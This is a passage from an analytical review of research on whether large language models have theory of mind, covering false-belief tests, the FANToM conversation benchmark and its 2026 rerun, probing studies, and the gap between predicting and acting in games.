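Kosinski then discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker in a room answers Chinese messages by following instructions, without understanding Chinese. Kosinski agrees that this person doesn't understand the messages, but compares them to a single neuron. He argues that if such rooms replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain and did the same work, the whole system would still understand Chinese and have theory of mind. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere between one neuron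 and a full brain, and leaves readers to decide whether language models have reached that point. This argument shows at most that a machine could have theory of mind, which doesn't help to decide whether GPT-4 did.

### Same answers, different methods

Hu and colleagues think the two sides often disagree because they mean different things by theory of mind. Those who credit models with it tend to ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while sceptics ask whether it reaches them in the same way. GPT-4 could give the same answers without reaching them in the same way. To illustrate Ullman's earlier point that a machine can pass a test without discrediting the test, they imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether an animal recognises its reflection, but it would not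 recognise itself.

They prefer the second question, but they also criticize altered stories as a way to answer it. As models improve, the stories have to get harder, and they then also test memory, vocabulary or physics. The review therefore recommends controls for these extra demands and scores from people who took the same test. Ullman co-wrote the review, so this is partly a criticism of his own 2023 paper, which had neither.

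Looking inside a model is a more direct approach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, during false-belief stories. The probes could identify what the character believed separately from what was true. Changing the activity in the directions the probes had found also changed the models' answers, even on other kinds of theory of mind task. So these models represented beliefs and used them, though not necessarily in the way people do.

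### Newer models

The best models now have little trouble with the classic stories. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked OpenAI models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of nearly 100% to the container that matched the character's false belief. GPT-4o assigned it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

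Altered stories are still harder for language models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case models had trained on his. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason at length before answering. The models solved most of the altered contents stories, including one with a see-through shoe box. Claude got full marks on these when it reasoned first, but made several errors with reasoning switched off.

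No model fully solved either of two altered transfer stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, but every model got this wrong, and Claude's reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task". In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got even half marks.

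De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised the plot and stopped checking the details. The wording of the stories may also be misleading. The reader is told that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away and is asked where he "will look for" the flower, which suggests that he hasn't seen it. There is only one story for each change, and there are no human scores.

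Better evidence comes from a larger set of results that they reprint, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected in 2025 with a reworded version of ToMi:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |

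All the models in the table except GPT-4o are reasoning models, and they have higher overall scores than GPT-4o. De Haan and colleagues see the results as a sign that reasoning makes models more robust. But several of the reasoning models got nearly every false-belief question right and most of the true-belief questions wrong, as a model would if it usually answered as though the character was mistaken. Errors in ToMi's official answers may explain part of the gap. With more reasoning, o3-mini did better on false-belief questions and worse on true-belief ones, while o1's true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort.

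Future scores may be harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a company trains a model on the examples it failed, which raises its score without changing how it reasons. They recommend testing open models that stay fixed, because outsiders can't tell what a closed model was trained on.

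## FANToM and how later models score on it

In the third paper Sap co-wrote on the question, he and his colleagues tested models on conversations, which have no narrator to reveal who saw what. Hyunwoo Kim of the Allen Institute for AI led the work, which appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their test, FANToM, has 256 conversations that people leave and rejoin, and about 10,000 questions about who knows what.

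A language model wrote the conversations, which are small talk about subjects like pets, fitness and retirement. Two or three characters start talking, and others join or leave for one of 64 listed reasons, such as a pet that needs attention. The researchers instructed the model not to repeat what a returning character had missed. GPT-4 then picked out the missed information and wrote questions and answers about it. Crowdworkers checked the results, and the researchers threw out the roughly 9% of question sets they marked as faulty.

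FANToM's conversations are also longer than ToMi's stories. A full conversation averages 24.5 turns of about 22 words each, while a ToMi story has about five sentences of about five words each.

### Linda's dog

In one example, Linda mentions the breed of her dog while Kailey is away. If David is the only other person there, the questions look like this:

| Question | Form | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
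| What breed does Kailey believe Linda's dog is? | Free answer, or a choice of two | She doesn't know |
| Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | A list, or yes or no for each person | Linda and David |
| Who knows this piece of information? (The question states the breed.) | A list, or yes or no for each person | Linda and David |

The second question takes one more step than the third, because the model must find the breed in the conversation before identifying who heard it. Some belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the dog. GPT-4 did slightly better on these than on the first-order ones, perhaps because the answer is often the same once the model has accounted for Kailey's absence.

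The wrong answer to the belief question is what someone who had heard the whole conversation would say. Kim and colleagues deliberately made it share more words with the conversation than the right answer does, so a model that copies the most relevant sentence will do worse than one that guesses.

Sometimes the returning character does have a belief, but a different one. Anna says she got through hard CrossFit workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina comes back after this and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her in the zone. According to the official answer, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. That is somewhat doubtful, since Gina may have no opinion about the CrossFit workouts, but it is clearly better than the alternative answer, that she knows about Anna's goals.

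### Illusory theory of mind

All the questions about the dog depend on whether Kailey was there when Linda mentioned its breed. Someone who has worked that out should get all of them right. When a model gets some right and fails others that need the same reasoning, Kim and colleagues call its success illusory theory of mind.

They measure this with an all-questions score, the share of cases in which a model answers every question about the same piece of information correctly. It leaves out the free-answer belief questions, which the human volunteers didn't get. Judging by the number of questions in the benchmark, a model needs roughly a dozen right answers to pass one set. These are the results from the October 2023 version of the paper, for shortened conversations that keep only the relevant part:

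| | Belief, choice of two | List who can answer | List who has the information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, June | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, June, chain-of-thought | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, October | 68.4% | 36.3% | 21.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4, October, chain-of-thought | 74.7% | 40.4% | 46.4% | 14.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% |

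Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, helped a lot but left GPT-4 far behind people. GPT-4's best score fell from 26.6% to 15.4% with the full conversations.

The June and October rows are for the same named version of GPT-4. The drop in score is too large to be chance with about 700 pieces of information, so OpenAI had probably changed something without changing the name. The drop illustrates why Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

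The human score of 87.5% is imprecise because it comes from only 32 sets, of which eleven student volunteers got 28 right. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The volunteers also had an easier task than the models. Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for someone who had already listed the names, so they didn't ask the volunteers those questions. The models had to answer them correctly for every character. People would probably have got most of them right, but any mistakes could have lowered their score.

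Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-4 did much better at choosing what Kailey believes than at listing who knows, although the first should depend on the second. Guessing explains much of this gap. A model that knew the answer in 47% of cases and guessed in the rest would score about 73% on a two-way choice, but guessing helps far less with a list. The all-questions score is also low partly because every answer in a set must be right. If GPT-4's mistakes on the five kinds of question were independent, it would have got about 8% of the sets completely right in June. It got 12.3%, so its answers were slightly more consistent than the separate scores would predict.

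The answers about individual characters are more direct evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4's answers about whether a character could answer the question matched its answers about whether that character had the information in 67% of cases, or 73% when it reasoned first. For GPT-3.5, reasoning first lowered the figure from 52% to 45%.

Chain-of-thought prompting also changed the errors models made. When listing who knew a piece of information, models mostly erred by including people who had missed it. They did this less with chain-of-thought prompting, but most of them more often left out people who had heard the information. The reasoning models in de Haan and colleagues' table show a similar tendency on ToMi.

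### Absent or fragile

Kim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind "has not yet emerged in any manner" in these models. This conclusion is much stronger than the "Clever Hans" paper's finding that models have some ability but that it isn't robust, although Sap, Xuhui Zhou and others co-wrote both papers within months of each other.

The milder finding fits FANToM's own results better. In June, GPT-4 got about a dozen linked answers right in more than a quarter of the sets. A model is very unlikely to do that by luck or by assuming that everyone knows everything, since in each of these sets someone has missed something. The result is poor for a model that Microsoft researchers had credited with a very advanced theory of mind, but it isn't zero. In the November 2023 blog post *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, Kim (2023) also makes a more cautious claim that is easier to defend,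 writing that no tested model showed "coherent" theory of mind.

Flan-T5-XL scored 0.1% before training on FANToM and 53.7% afterwards, on conversation topics it had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that even training on the test doesn't produce coherent reasoning. But training on this type of question also let a fairly small model double GPT-4's best score.

Kim and colleagues repeat Sap's 2022 suggestion that models should learn partly from interaction when they discuss their results. Sap has since co-written *Social World Models* (2025) with Zhou, Kim and two others. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) also cites a 2026 paper he co-wrote on building social world models with language models.

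On the web page with FANToM's code and newer scores, Kim and colleagues write that machines "do not have minds, emotions, or intentions" but need social reasoning to understand information better. The first claim, like Sap's comment to the Times, is about whether the ability is real, and no FANToM score could confirm or refute it.

### The models of 2024

Newer models didn't do better at first. GPT-4o, from May 2024, got an all-questions score of 2.0%, the highest of the 15 models in Kim and colleagues' updated table. They also tested the models on control conversations in which nobody misses anything:

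| Model | List who has the information: someone missed it | Same question: nobody missed it | All questions: someone missed it | All questions: nobody missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 90.8% | 2.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.4% | 96.1% | 0.5% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus seem to have listed everyone in the conversation almost every time, which is right only when nobody has missed anything. Yet Claude 3 Opus chose the right belief 79% of the time and scored 83% on the yes-or-no version of the list question. It could often identify that a particular person didn't know something, but then listed that person among those who did. This is a clearer case of illusory theory of mind than GPT-4's. It also suggests that the difficulty was partly with making lists, since a model that couldn't track who was present would have done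 badly on the other questions too.

GPT-4o failed more than half of the control sets, in which no one has a false belief. Some of its failures on the main test must therefore have causes other than difficulty with false beliefs. The original scoring program may be one cause, because it searched the answers for particular words. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored only 17% on one set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing should give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that some of its answers weren't in a form the program could recognise.

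### The 2026 rerun

In 2026 Lukas Frei posted a rerun of FANToM on the online forum LessWrong. To save time and money, he used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, and he replaced the old scoring program with a language model, GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.5 got an all-questions score of 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60%.

Frei compares these figures with the 12.3% GPT-4 scored in 2023 without chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's 26.6% with chain-of-thought prompting is probably a fairer comparison, since newer models of this kind usually reason before they answer. GPT-5.5 still scored two and a half times as high. A proper comparison would also need GPT-4's answers to the same 174 sets, marked by the same grader.

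Frei's sets also differ from those used in 2023. The 2023 questions were about information that someone had missed, while Frei kept the benchmark's mix of missed information and information open to everyone. Models score much higher on the second kind. If a quarter of the sets were of that kind, GPT-4o's 2.0% would become about 13% without any improvement in the model. This difference can't fully explain the new results, however. With the same mix, GPT-5.5 would have needed about 57% on the harder sets to reach 67.4% overall, even if it had got every easier set right.

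Scores have therefore improved a lot, though the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. It is harder to say how much of it comes from better social reasoning, because FANToM has been public since 2023 and the new models may have been trained on it. The remaining gap between models and people is also uncertain, because GPT-5.5's score, based on 174 sets, could be off by about seven points either way, and the human score comes from those 32 sets without yes-or-no questions.

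One of the two main types of error Frei found was failing to account for a character's absence. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story.

In other cases the models were too cautious. Tatianna tells a group that she has used her experience of overcoming challenges to help others. Cash is there when Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity, but GPT-5.5 didn't count him as knowing without a more explicit sign. Frei says this caution made models leave people out of lists fairly persistently. In 2023 the more common mistake was to include people who didn't know.

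Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know the tradition, because she wasn't there. The model answered that Collin believes she does know it, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. Frei calls this answer "not obviously wrong", which is too mild, because the question was about Collin's belief and only the model's answer accounts for his mistake. In a reply to a reader, Frei suggested that such tests should assess a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

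The models again did better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing who knew something. People scored about the same on both. Guessing still helps when there are only two choices, but the errors in the lists show that even these models don't reliably keep track of who knows what.

### Predicting a move and making one

Riemer and colleagues object to nearly all of these tests because the model only answers questions. They call predicting what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and adapting one's own behaviour to others *functional* theory of mind. We can learn something about people's functional theory of mind by testing the literal kind, because someone who expects you to play rock will normally play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the problem a "knowing-doing gap".

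They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many fewer points a player scores than the best possible strategy would. Choosing at random gives a regret of about 1 per round, and perfect play gives 0. They also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

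| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock, paper, scissors, LLaMA-2 correctly predicted its opponent's next move but still played almost at random. Random play is the game-theoretic solution, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that it makes little sense against someone who has played rock 50 times in a row, and that models in real use have to deal with their actual partners.

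The gap is real, but calling it a lack of theory of mind is questionable. The simple program does very well by counting moves, without representing anyone's beliefs. Misreading the opponent doesn't explain the models' failure either. When Riemer and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, its regret was still 0.24, three times the program's. They attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of past rounds. Poor reasoning of this kind is a serious flaw in an assistant, but a person who understood others perfectly and made bad decisions would still have theory of mind in the usual sense.

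The last row of the table, for the DeepSeek model, is harder to explain. The model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, played better than the program but predicted much worse than the other models. It was less dependable against opponents that reacted to its moves. In rock, paper, scissors its regret rose to 0.91, but in a game about coordinating with a partner it did better than the program. So neither playing well nor predicting a partner well shows that a model can do the other.

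Riemer and colleagues see FANToM as complementary to their work, since Kim and colleagues also found that a model can do well on one measure and badly on another when the two should agree. But FANToM only compares answers with other answers. The model reads the whole conversation as an onlooker, whereas an assistant in real use would be a participant, as Frei points out, and would have to decide what to tell Kailey when she came back.
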